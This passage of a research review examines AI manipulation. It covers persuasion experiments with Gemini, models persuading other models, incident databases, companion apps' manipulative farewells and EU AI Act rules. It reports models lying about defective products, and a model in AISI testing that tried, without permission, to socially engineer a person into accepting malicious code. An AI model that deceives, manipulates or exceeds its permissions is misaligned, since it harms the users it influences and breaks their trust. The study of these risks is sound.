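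The contests with human experts ended with a similar test, in which AI and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had already raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

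### Propensity and efficacy

All these experiments measure persuasion, whether the means are fair or unfair. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation itself in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include El-Sayed and Weidinger, whose taxonomies were discussed earlier. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

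The experiments measured propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, and is a proxy for process harm. Efficacy is how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, and is a proxy for outcome harm. A chatbot that tries to frighten every user but doesn't change anyone's beliefs or behaviour has high propensity and no efficacy.

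Participants first rated their view on a subject from 0 to 100 and were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Gemini was instructed not to deceive one of these groups and explicitly instructed to use manipulative cues with the other. After at least five exchanges, participants gave their view again and faced two decisions, the second involving their own money.

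| Domain | Subject | First decision | Decision about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Dividing an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake a $1 bonus on the chosen division |
| Health | Choosing between two food supplements | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

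Akbulut and colleagues had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. (The sums are those for the US.)

Gemini was most effective in finance. With either set of instructions, it did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them, and getting people to stake their bonus. In public policy it did better at changing beliefs and getting signatures but not at raising donations. In health it had no significant effect on either decision. The version told to manipulate reversed more beliefs than the cards did, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

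The health result does not necessarily mean that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The cards in that domain, presented as reviews by other users, worked unusually well, so they were harder for Gemini to beat. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

Another language model searched the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it did not. AISI reports that in its own testing in summer 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without permission, to try to get a person to accept malicious code.

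On public policy, however, one version of Gemini used more than three times as many cues as the other with no detectable gain in changing beliefs or behaviour. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move in Gemini's direction, while those who heard it malign other groups or cast doubt on the world around them were more likely to change their beliefs. These are only correlations, which Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear and guilt mostly with people who were already resisting.

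The experiment therefore gives little support for predicting harm from a count of manipulative cues. The count still matters to anyone who holds, like Susser and colleagues, that manipulation is wrong in itself. Two catalogues could rank the same model differently if one is based on how often the model produces manipulative cues and the other on how those cues affect people.

Efficacy has its own weakness as a measure of manipulation, because it counts someone who moved $200 to the safe fund after a clear explanation of risk the same as someone who did so out of panic. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

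Results also differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. In public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to action. Most of the other evidence comes from British adults, so a worldwide ranking of manipulation based on it would require a lot of extrapolation.

### Tests in which models persuade other models

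Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as the audience. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten recent models could persuade language models playing voters. In one test, each model tried to reverse a voter's attitude, and succeeded to some degree in 82% to 99% of attempts. In the other, each tried to change how the voter would vote, and succeeded in 65% to 94%. Version 1.5 of the report has no new results on people, but it summarises an experiment with human participants from the previous version.

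The high success rates are weak evidence of how easily people can be manipulated. In the previous version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), model voters shifted by 2.78 points on average and humans by 0.51. The researchers concluded that models cannot stand in for people in assessments of this risk. They later suggested that models give way so easily because developers train them to please whoever they are talking to. Extra training on how people resist persuasion cut the average shift of one small model by 62%. Such training could help protect AI agents that negotiate or buy things on someone's behalf, but it does not protect that person from manipulation.

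In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's research, Gausen (2025) gives a more general reason for testing persuasion on people. An automated test can find a persuasive argument in a model's reply, but how well it works depends on the reader, their prior beliefs and the context.

Tests without people are more useful for studying propensity. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one setting, a model sold a product, sometimes a defective one, to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. In another, it argued for a false claim in front of three jurors, who were also models. The researchers varied whether the instructions allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how much it needed manipulation to succeed.

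A model that manipulated a lot in one setting did not reliably do so in others. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in five of the settings and compared each pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative as a seller. The Shanghai results were similar. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, had the lowest success rate of the ten models tested at reversing attitudes and the highest at changing votes.

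Part of the inconsistency may come from the measures. In the debate, Zaman and colleagues counted how often the jurors changed their minds, which measures efficacy. In the sales setting, they counted misleading and false answers, which measures propensity. In a third setting, they measured how much a model kept for itself instead of contributing to a common fund, which many people would call selfish but not manipulative. Also, with only six models to rank, a single correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation.

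The researchers also found that models misstated facts mostly when the truth would have kept them from succeeding, as with a defective product. Instructions and rewards mattered more when models could misrepresent what they would do or act against someone's interests. The researchers correctly predicted that this second pattern would hold in a sixth setting, in which a model sorted a user's email under secret orders to bury certain complaints. A test that varies only the instructions could therefore miss that a model would lie about a bad product.

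### Facts or mental shortcuts?

The experiments on political opinions mostly suggest that AI persuades by supplying more information than a human can, whereas most accounts of manipulation describe it as exploiting mental shortcuts. Facts and evidence worked better than stories or appeals to values, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive both humans and AI were. When AI was limited to human speed in the contests with experts, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

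However, people can also use the number of claims as a shortcut for judging a position. Someone who cannot check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour may reason that a position supported by so many is probably right. Hackenburg and colleagues give this as one of three possible explanations. The others are that each claim adds a little weight, and that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Their data cannot distinguish between the three.

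The results are worrying if a shortcut should lead people roughly where good reasons would. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied. On this question, the results support the United Nations panel's confident view more than Bengio and colleagues' doubts. The DeepMind experiment randomly assigned Gemini to argue for or against a policy, so chance partly determined what some people ended up believing.

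The follow-up, however, gives slight evidence that people thought about the AI's arguments at least as much as those of human persuaders. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the humans' did, although the humans' remaining effect was too small for a good comparison.

A better experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping the strength of the case the same, for example by adding true but irrelevant facts. If those facts also changed people's minds, people would be using the number of claims as a shortcut for judging the case. Another experiment would give some participants time and tools to check the claims. If the persuasive effect shrank mainly where the claims were false, that would suggest people can reason well about such arguments given the chance.

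Neither account explains actions well. Some of the eight strategies in the petition experiments used familiar shortcuts, such as getting people to agree to something small before asking for more. All eight worked, and none worked much better than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the hardest part of getting people to act may be getting them into the conversation at all.

The experiments on political opinions provide little evidence that AI is an expert at exploiting guilt, fear and personal weakness. But a long list of claims, nearly a third of them false, is closer to the misrepresentation in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation than to what they call rational persuasion. There is also little evidence here on some of the shortcuts that most concern designers of persuasive technology. Akbulut and colleagues included social pressure and false urgency among their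 eight cues but calculated correlations only for cues with more than 150 observations, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of flattery.

### What the laboratory leaves out

**Attention** is the most obvious omission, because participants were paid to talk. In the contests with experts, the typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign could get 1% of voters to have such a conversation, and each was still 1.9 points more favourable months later, the average shift across all voters would be 0.019 points. A poster that moved every voter by 0.05 points would have a larger total effect. Companies that run popular chatbots are in a different position, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

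Repetition could make the effects larger. Suppose someone talks to the same persuasive chatbot every month, 40% of any effect survives from one month to the next, and the effects add up. The total just after each conversation would approach 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, times the effect of a single one. If each conversation moved the person by 12 points, the shift would level off at 20 points. But people may also get bored, or notice that the chatbot always takes the same side. Researchers don't yet know whether repetition strengthens the effects or wears them out.

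Long relationships are even harder to reproduce. The human persuaders in these contests were strangers to their listeners, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, relatives and doctors. AI's lead might disappear against someone the listener trusts, or grow if the AI becomes the trusted friend. Gausen reports that in AISI's studies of people who used AI over a longer period, they wanted more of its company while enjoying it less, and became most attached to AI that made moderate attempts to build a relationship. Whether attached users are easier to persuade is still unknown.

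Participants also heard only one side, so the experiments cannot show how much rival persuaders would cancel each other out. Zaman and colleagues did include an honest opponent in their debates, and found that the jurors' prior beliefs mattered about four times as much as the next most important factor. But the jurors were AI models, so this is at best weak evidence about people.

Finally, the stakes were low. Nobody lost more than a few pounds, and most of the opinions concerned policies that participants could do little about. People may resist harder when their savings or health are at risk. They may also be easier to persuade when they are frightened or ill, which is hard to judge from ordinary volunteers in a calm setting. Controlled trials can show that AI can influence people, but they can't test for the severe harms near the top of the catalogues, because researchers must not cause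 them.

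## Incident records and studies of AI products in use

To study how AI affects people outside laboratory trials, researchers collect news reports of harm and sort them into the categories that risk catalogues use for predicted risks. Fraud is among the most common categories in these records, and emotional dependence is among the least common. But when researchers said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies were manipulative, and this kind of manipulation probably almost never appears in the records.

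### Who collects incidents, and how

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in the real world. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article. Editors review each report and group reports of the same event into a single incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm, and an "issue" as a harm that might happen. An entry therefore does not mean that anyone has proved the harm or AI's part in it.

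By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July, which brought the incident numbering up to 1,618. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how the OECD uses software to collect reports of AI incidents and hazards. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of articles that mention AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant clusters, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then check each label against the individual articles.

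The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. Manipulation is not listed as a harm, so it counts as an incident only if it led to one of the four or itself violated a right.

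In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Qiao and colleagues give about 2,700 for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Some of this growth reflects increased news coverage of AI, since incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The monitor can also count an event twice, because an article published more than four days after the event is likely to be recorded as a separate event.

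MIT's incident tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads them and assigns each incident a domain and subdomain from the MIT taxonomy, a cause, a risk level under the EU AI Act and a severity rating. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the method, and *How is AI harming us?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative) gives the current total as 1,600 incidents. The model has to choose one subdomain per incident, so a scam that also spreads political falsehoods is counted under only one of the two relevant subdomains.

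For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. After some rewording of the instructions, the best model agreed with the experts' joint answers at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. With only ten incidents, however, a single changed answer can move some of the scores by ten percentage points.

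### How common each harm is

The AI Incident Database publishes an earlier set of automatic labels for 988 incidents. *RiskNet*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), applies the MIT categories to 54,386 incidents that software extracted from English and Chinese news. The table shows both alongside the severity ranking from the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues.

| Risk | AI Incident Database | RiskNet | Experts' severity ranking |
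|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 25.6% | 19.8% | Outside top five |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | 11.8% | Outside top five |
| False or misleading information | 10.6% | 11.1% | 5th |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 8.5% | Under 6% | Outside top five |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4.0% at most | Under 6% | 20th |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 0.6% | 18.2% | Joint 1st |

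Two figures in the first column come from subtraction. Only 40 of the 988 incidents fall outside the five largest domains, so at most 40 can involve overreliance. Malicious actors account for 283 incidents. Of these, 193 are fraud and 84 are disinformation, leaving six for cyberattacks and weapons.

Fraud has since grown. In a larger run, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 426 incidents (35%) to malicious actors. Of these, 329 fall under fraud and targeted manipulation, which is about 27% of all incidents and leaves at most 8% for disinformation. Among incidents from 2025 alone, malicious actors account for 57%.

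None of these sources separates targeted manipulation from the scams, cheating and sexual images in the same subdomain. The most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos, so the subdomain probably consists mostly of fakes. Its high ranking is therefore weak evidence that AI often manipulates people in other ways.

RiskNet's very different figure for cyberattacks suggests that the order depends heavily on the sources. About two thirds of the reports behind its incidents come from a commercial collection of Chinese news. The labels are also unreliable, since the model that assigned them scored only 0.58 out of 1 on subdomains in a test. It is unclear whether the sources or the labelling errors matter more.

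*Whose Risks Count?* by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) has the largest pooled count. It merges the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC collection. Removing duplicates and events without actual harm left 9,001 incidents up to September 2026. Malicious use accounts for 43% of them and failures of AI system safety for 13%.

They then kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. Malicious use fell to 8% and safety failures rose to 30%, mainly because the records name no provider or deployer for 1,706 of the malicious incidents. A regulator who starts from companies will therefore see a smaller share of malicious use and a larger share of safety failures than one who starts from victims.

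### Frequency against severity

Ranking risks by frequency and by severity gives nearly opposite orders at the extremes. Cyberattacks and weapons tie for first in the experts' ranking but account for only six of the 988 incidents. Both rankings can be right because the experts were estimating the chance of disasters that have not happened. Fraud is common in the records but did not reach the experts' top five. Overreliance is low on both lists.

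Ranking recorded incidents by severity would give yet another order. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews found 37 cases of violent or unsafe content in the database for 2025 and called this category the most severe, though it was less frequent than others. Some cases involved chatbots that gave dangerous advice about self-harm. One concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Some of the gravest harm thus comes from conversations with chatbots, which make up a small part of the records.

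MIT's tracker also rates severity, but the two experts in its pilot agreed little on it, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.31. Both read the same reports under the same instructions, so any ranking by recorded severity will depend a good deal on who rates the incidents.

### Three cases

*Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an influence operation in which a commercial group ran more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write for the personas and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the content went viral. This was not necessarily a failure, because the operators seem to have wanted long, low-key contact rather than viral posts. Anthropic could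 see what the operators asked Claude to do but not whether any reader's opinion changed.

Fraud leaves clearer evidence. In February 2025, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, someone used AI to alter their face in video calls and posed as people with claims on FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Two companies that bought such claims reportedly lost over $5.6 million. AI was only part of the deception, since the impostor also used forged identity documents, but the victims eventually knew that they had been deceived and how much they had lost.

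Harm from companion chatbots is far harder to establish. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother sued the app's maker and Google, alleging that the product had drawn him into a harmful dependence. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what part the chatbot had played.

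### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Researchers can study how products behave without waiting for a death or a lawsuit. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined the moment when a user tries to leave, which is when an app that profits from attention has most to gain by applying pressure. They collected 1,200 farewells by having a language model play the user in conversations with six popular companion apps, say goodbye, and record the reply.

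Five of the six apps used manipulative tactics, in 37% of farewells on average. The other, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did. De Freitas and colleagues identified six tactics: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, suggesting that the chatbot would suffer alone, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physically holding the user back.

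They then ran four experiments with 3,300 American adults in total, comparing manipulative farewells with ordinary ones. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People presumably do very little after an ordinary farewell, so this increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained why people stayed. The tactics also made participants more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may gain a few minutes of use now but lose customers later.

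The audit is good evidence of the apps' propensity to manipulate, and the experiments are evidence of efficacy, but neither measures harm. Staying five minutes longer hurts hardly anyone, and the study did not follow lonely users for months to see whether repeated pressure made them dependent. A plea not to leave, like other guilt trips, also fits badly with the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

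At the average rate, an app whose users said goodbye a million times a day would send about 370,000 of these replies daily. Few would meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and newspapers would be very unlikely to report any of them.

### Why manipulation goes unrecorded

Incident records miss manipulation partly because people who do not notice that they have been manipulated do not report it.

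**Counting by incident** can hide harm that is spread across many people. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, yet a database can record such an episode as one incident. A companion app that made a million people slightly lonelier would also count as one incident, or more likely none. Mylius told Booth that harms such as disinformation and the erosion of rights are less obvious in individual cases but add up.

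News coverage favours striking events. Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. In the RiskNet data, about 30% of incidents have only one report each, while the most heavily covered incident has 151. Since so many incidents were reported only once, many others were probably never reported.

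Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their own filings.

Showing that a chatbot caused harm is also difficult, because people who are already vulnerable tend to use chatbots more. Journalists and lawyers can make a case when there are chat logs and an event with a clear date, so tragedies are again more likely to be recorded than slow decline.

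The databases can also overstate harm, because they include unproved allegations, and Atherton thinks that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise in incidents. Fraud goes unreported too, so undercounting changes the order only if it is worse for some harms than for others. The AI Incident Database has 193 incidents of fraud and targeted manipulation and 40 leftover incidents. If all 40 were cases of overreliance, overreliance would be the more common problem in reality as long as its cases were less than about a fifth as likely to be recorded as cases of fraud or targeted manipulation. That seems quite possible, because victims of overreliance often fail to notice the harm.

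### Whether few records mean a small risk

The simpler explanation for the scarcity of records is that there is little harm. People are used to advertising and flattery, and may discount what a chatbot tells them. An event also doesn't have to be enormous to be recorded; the AI Incident Database includes a scam in which an elderly woman in Scotland reportedly lost £17,000. If chatbots were talking large numbers of people out of their savings, relatives and banks would notice, and some of those cases should have surfaced by now.

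How strongly a lack of records suggests that a form of manipulation is rare depends on how likely records would be if it were common. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the manipulation is common or rare, and that if it is rare there is a 95% chance of finding few records. For public propaganda, which people can search for, the chance of finding few records might be only 20% if it were common. Finding few records should then lower the probability that it is common from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. For manipulation in private conversations, that chance might be 80% even if it were common, so the probability would fall only to 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why few records can be reassuring about propaganda and almost uninformative about companion apps.

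Better data could distinguish between the two explanations. The easiest method uses the overlap between databases. If one lists 100 cases of chatbot dependence, another lists 80, and 20 appear in both, then the first contains a quarter of the second's cases. If it also contains a quarter of all cases, there are about 400 in total. Epidemiologists estimate unreported illness this way, and Booth reports that Mylius is working on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance. But the method assumes that each database collects cases independently, and these rely on much the same news, so their overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The method also cannot count cases that nobody noticed.

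To count manipulative replies without waiting for complaints, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations from users who agree to share them. This would extend the audit of farewells, in which a model played the user, to real people and whole relationships. It would still not show how the replies affected people.

The most informative test would be a year-long trial inside a product. A company could give a random group of users a version without guilt appeals or unearned praise and everyone else the ordinary one, then compare the two groups' spending, hours of use, loneliness and contact with friends. If the groups ended up alike, the small number of recorded cases would probably reflect a small harm, at least from those tactics. If users of the ordinary version were poorer or lonelier and hardly any of them had complained, the records would be missing most of the harm.

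## How laws and company policies use the lists

A catalogue can list manipulation without defining it precisely, but lawmakers who want to punish it have to decide which techniques count, who is responsible and how much harm warrants punishment. Companies similarly have to decide which abilities to test for before releasing a model. Most of the resulting laws and company policies deal with harm that is large or easy to prove, so they largely omit the slow influence that incident records also miss.

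### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, sets detailed requirements for high-risk ones, requires disclosure for limited-risk ones and sets no rules for the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, with harmful manipulation first and the exploitation of vulnerabilities second. All the bans carry the same maximum fine, so the numbering, like that of the MIT domains, is not a ranking.

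Rules outside the top tier can also apply to manipulation. A system built to influence how people vote is high-risk even if its methods are fair, and a chatbot must generally tell users that it is a machine. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

The MIT repository scatters manipulation over several headings, which mainly inconveniences researchers, but in the AI Act the heading determines the penalty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives 3% of turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million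 for manipulating people and up to €300 million for failing to assess whether its model could manipulate them.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 left them in place and added a ninth ban, on AI that makes images of child abuse or sexual images of people without their consent. They also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. For systems that influence voting, those rules now start in December 2027.

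### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on interpreting it, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks down into five conditions. The table applies the conditions to the earlier invented example, in which a companion chatbot learned to flatter because users rated flattery highly, and a lonely man moved from a $10 subscription to a $40 one.

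| Condition | Meaning | The flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Both the provider and a business that deploys the system are responsible | Met |
| The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances | Probably met |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The person's ability to decide is appreciably impaired, and they choose something they otherwise wouldn't have | Hard to prove for one man |
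| Significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Harm may be physical, psychological or financial | Doubtful for $30 a month |
| A plausible causal link connects technique, decision and harm | The guidelines treat this as a further condition | Depends on the two rows above |

A case fails if any condition is missing. The third condition is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the man would have done without the flattery. Suppose 30 of every 100 users upgrade when the chatbot flatters them and 20 do when it doesn't. Flattery then accounts for 10 of the 30 upgrades, but nobody can identify which users it persuaded. A regulator would do better to bring a case about users as a group, which the wording allows.

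The fourth condition would still be an obstacle. Among a million users, the flattery would produce 100,000 extra upgrades and cost users $36 million a year, but each person who upgraded because of it would lose only $360 a year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, scale and cumulative effects count towards the severity of a harm under the guidelines, but the effect on individuals should still be significant. Taking a small amount from each of many people may therefore be legal under this article, even if the total is large.

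The ban thus depends on harmful outcomes. A chatbot that bypasses someone's reasoning without doing them significant damage does not break Article 5, even though Susser and colleagues regard bypassing reasoning as the basic wrong of manipulation. Under the guidelines, for example, a music service may detect users' moods and recommend songs to match if it avoids giving them too much depressing music.

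Other laws may fill part of this gap. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, notes that EU consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause consumers financial harm, whether or not they involve AI. That law requires showing only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision. The man with the $40 subscription would probably have a better chance under it, although the average-consumer standard fits his case poorly if the chatbot has adapted to his particular loneliness.

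The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, which would exclude a chatbot that nobody meant to be manipulative. The recital says only that a company need not have intended significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as applying the ban even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. Developers now know that training on user approval can produce flattery, so they would struggle to call it incidental. But the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. A court might read "purposefully" more literally.

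The guidelines are fairly clear on two of the hard cases discussed earlier. An emotional appeal is lawful if it is open and accurate, so the charity chatbot that announces its tactics is allowed. A technique that the person is aware of can still be unlawful if they cannot resist it, so some guilt trips and nagging could be covered. In this respect, the legal idea of manipulation is broader than hidden influence. The guidelines also exempt false statements that a chatbot makes by mistake, provided the company has warned users that this can happen.

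Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness or grief, so a chatbot that exploits either would have to fall under 5(1)(a) to be banned, unless the person's age or circumstances bring them within 5(1)(b).

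### The dispute over "subliminal"

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, covered manipulation only if it used subliminal techniques or exploited the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Manipulation and the AI Act* (not the 2025 work of the same name), which recommended deleting the word "subliminal" and adding societal harm to the harms covered.

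The paper's objection was that people can consciously see or hear most AI-driven influence, whereas a stimulus is usually called subliminal only if it lasts less than 50 milliseconds. For example, a system might work out from sensors that someone hasn't refilled a water bottle for hours, then show them an advertisement for Coca-Cola. The draft would not have covered this, because the person can see the advertisement, even if they don't know why it appeared at that moment.

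Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, added that the word "subliminal" is nearly impossible to apply. The evidence that subliminal messages change behaviour at all is mixed. Proving a message was subliminal is also paradoxical, because once a viewer has noticed it, the company can say it was noticeable. The threshold of awareness also varies between people, and in the same person with tiredness, hunger and age. If courts used an average person's threshold, they would give less protection to people with weaker senses. If they used each victim's own threshold, a company could be liable because somebody happened to be looking away.

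Attention makes the line even harder to draw. Cohen describes an airline website that preselects a seat for a fee and puts the free option in small print. Everyone can see the small print, but many people will not notice it. For Cohen, the real danger is that AI can learn what each person will miss and when, which the draft did not address.

The final text kept "subliminal" but added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which answers most of the objection. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the guidelines now also count misdirection as a subliminal technique. This stretches the word to cases Cohen thought it could not sensibly describe, but that matters less because the same conduct could also qualify as manipulative.

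Cohen also objected that the draft treated only some groups as vulnerable, although machine learning can find weaknesses in anyone. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's website, proposed that any psychological trait should count as a vulnerability once a system measures and exploits it. Lawmakers did not go that far. They added social and economic circumstances to the list of vulnerabilities, though the guidelines' definition of manipulative techniques covers psychological weaknesses more generally.

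### The dispute over harm to society

Supporters of including societal harm argued that manipulation can damage a democracy while barely hurting any of the people manipulated. A voter whom a chatbot misleads into staying at home loses no money and suffers no injury, but if chatbots mislead a million voters this way, the election may produce a government that most people did not want. Both the Future of Life Institute and Cohen used political manipulation as their main example.

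"Harm to society" could mean almost anything, and officials might use it against ordinary campaigning. The institute suggested limiting the term to damage to democracy, the rule of law and equality, or borrowing a narrower definition from the EU's law on online platforms. It also expected a ban on harmful manipulation to cost businesses little, because it would affect only a few systems.

Lawmakers extended the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act to cover financial harm and harm to groups, but not harm to society. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that using personal profiles to target political messages could affect citizens significantly without causing them "significant harm" as the Act defines it. Voters misled this way may therefore have no protection under Article 5, although unlabelled deepfakes on matters of public interest could fall under the ban.

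The article on the OECD's website proposed adding loss of time and loss of autonomy to the list of harms. Either addition would have covered companion apps that pressure users to stay. But adding loss of autonomy would have made nearly all manipulation illegal, since by most definitions manipulation inherently damages autonomy. Lawmakers who wanted to allow moderate nudges and emotional advertising had a reason to reject it. Leaving out loss of time is harder to justify, because regulators can measure the time users lose and companies earn money from it.

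### The Code of Practice

The AI Act addresses large-scale manipulation through its rules for models rather than its bans. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they are assessing and reducing systemic risks. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

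The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and when people cannot reasonably detect the influence. This covers misled voters, and would also cover a minister whom a model talked into a bad decision.

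For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could occur, tests the model, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reports to the Commission's AI Office. The procedure does not forbid persuasive models. The Code leaves the developer to set the risk levels, which is difficult when a 12-point effect on an opinion scale is such weak evidence of what happens in an election.

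Unplanned flattery fits the description poorly. A popular companion app could easily affect a large population, but "strategic" suggests a plan, and most companions influence customers one at a time, without a common message. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, so a conscientious developer could assess emotional dependence anyway, though others could probably leave it out.

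OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the four risks, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff. The Commission's early attention has gone to other risks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about claims that new models are harder to monitor. There is no sign that it asked about harmful manipulation. That may change, since a forum that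 advises on the Act discussed AI companions the same month as a possible subject for its work.

### Rules in the United States and China

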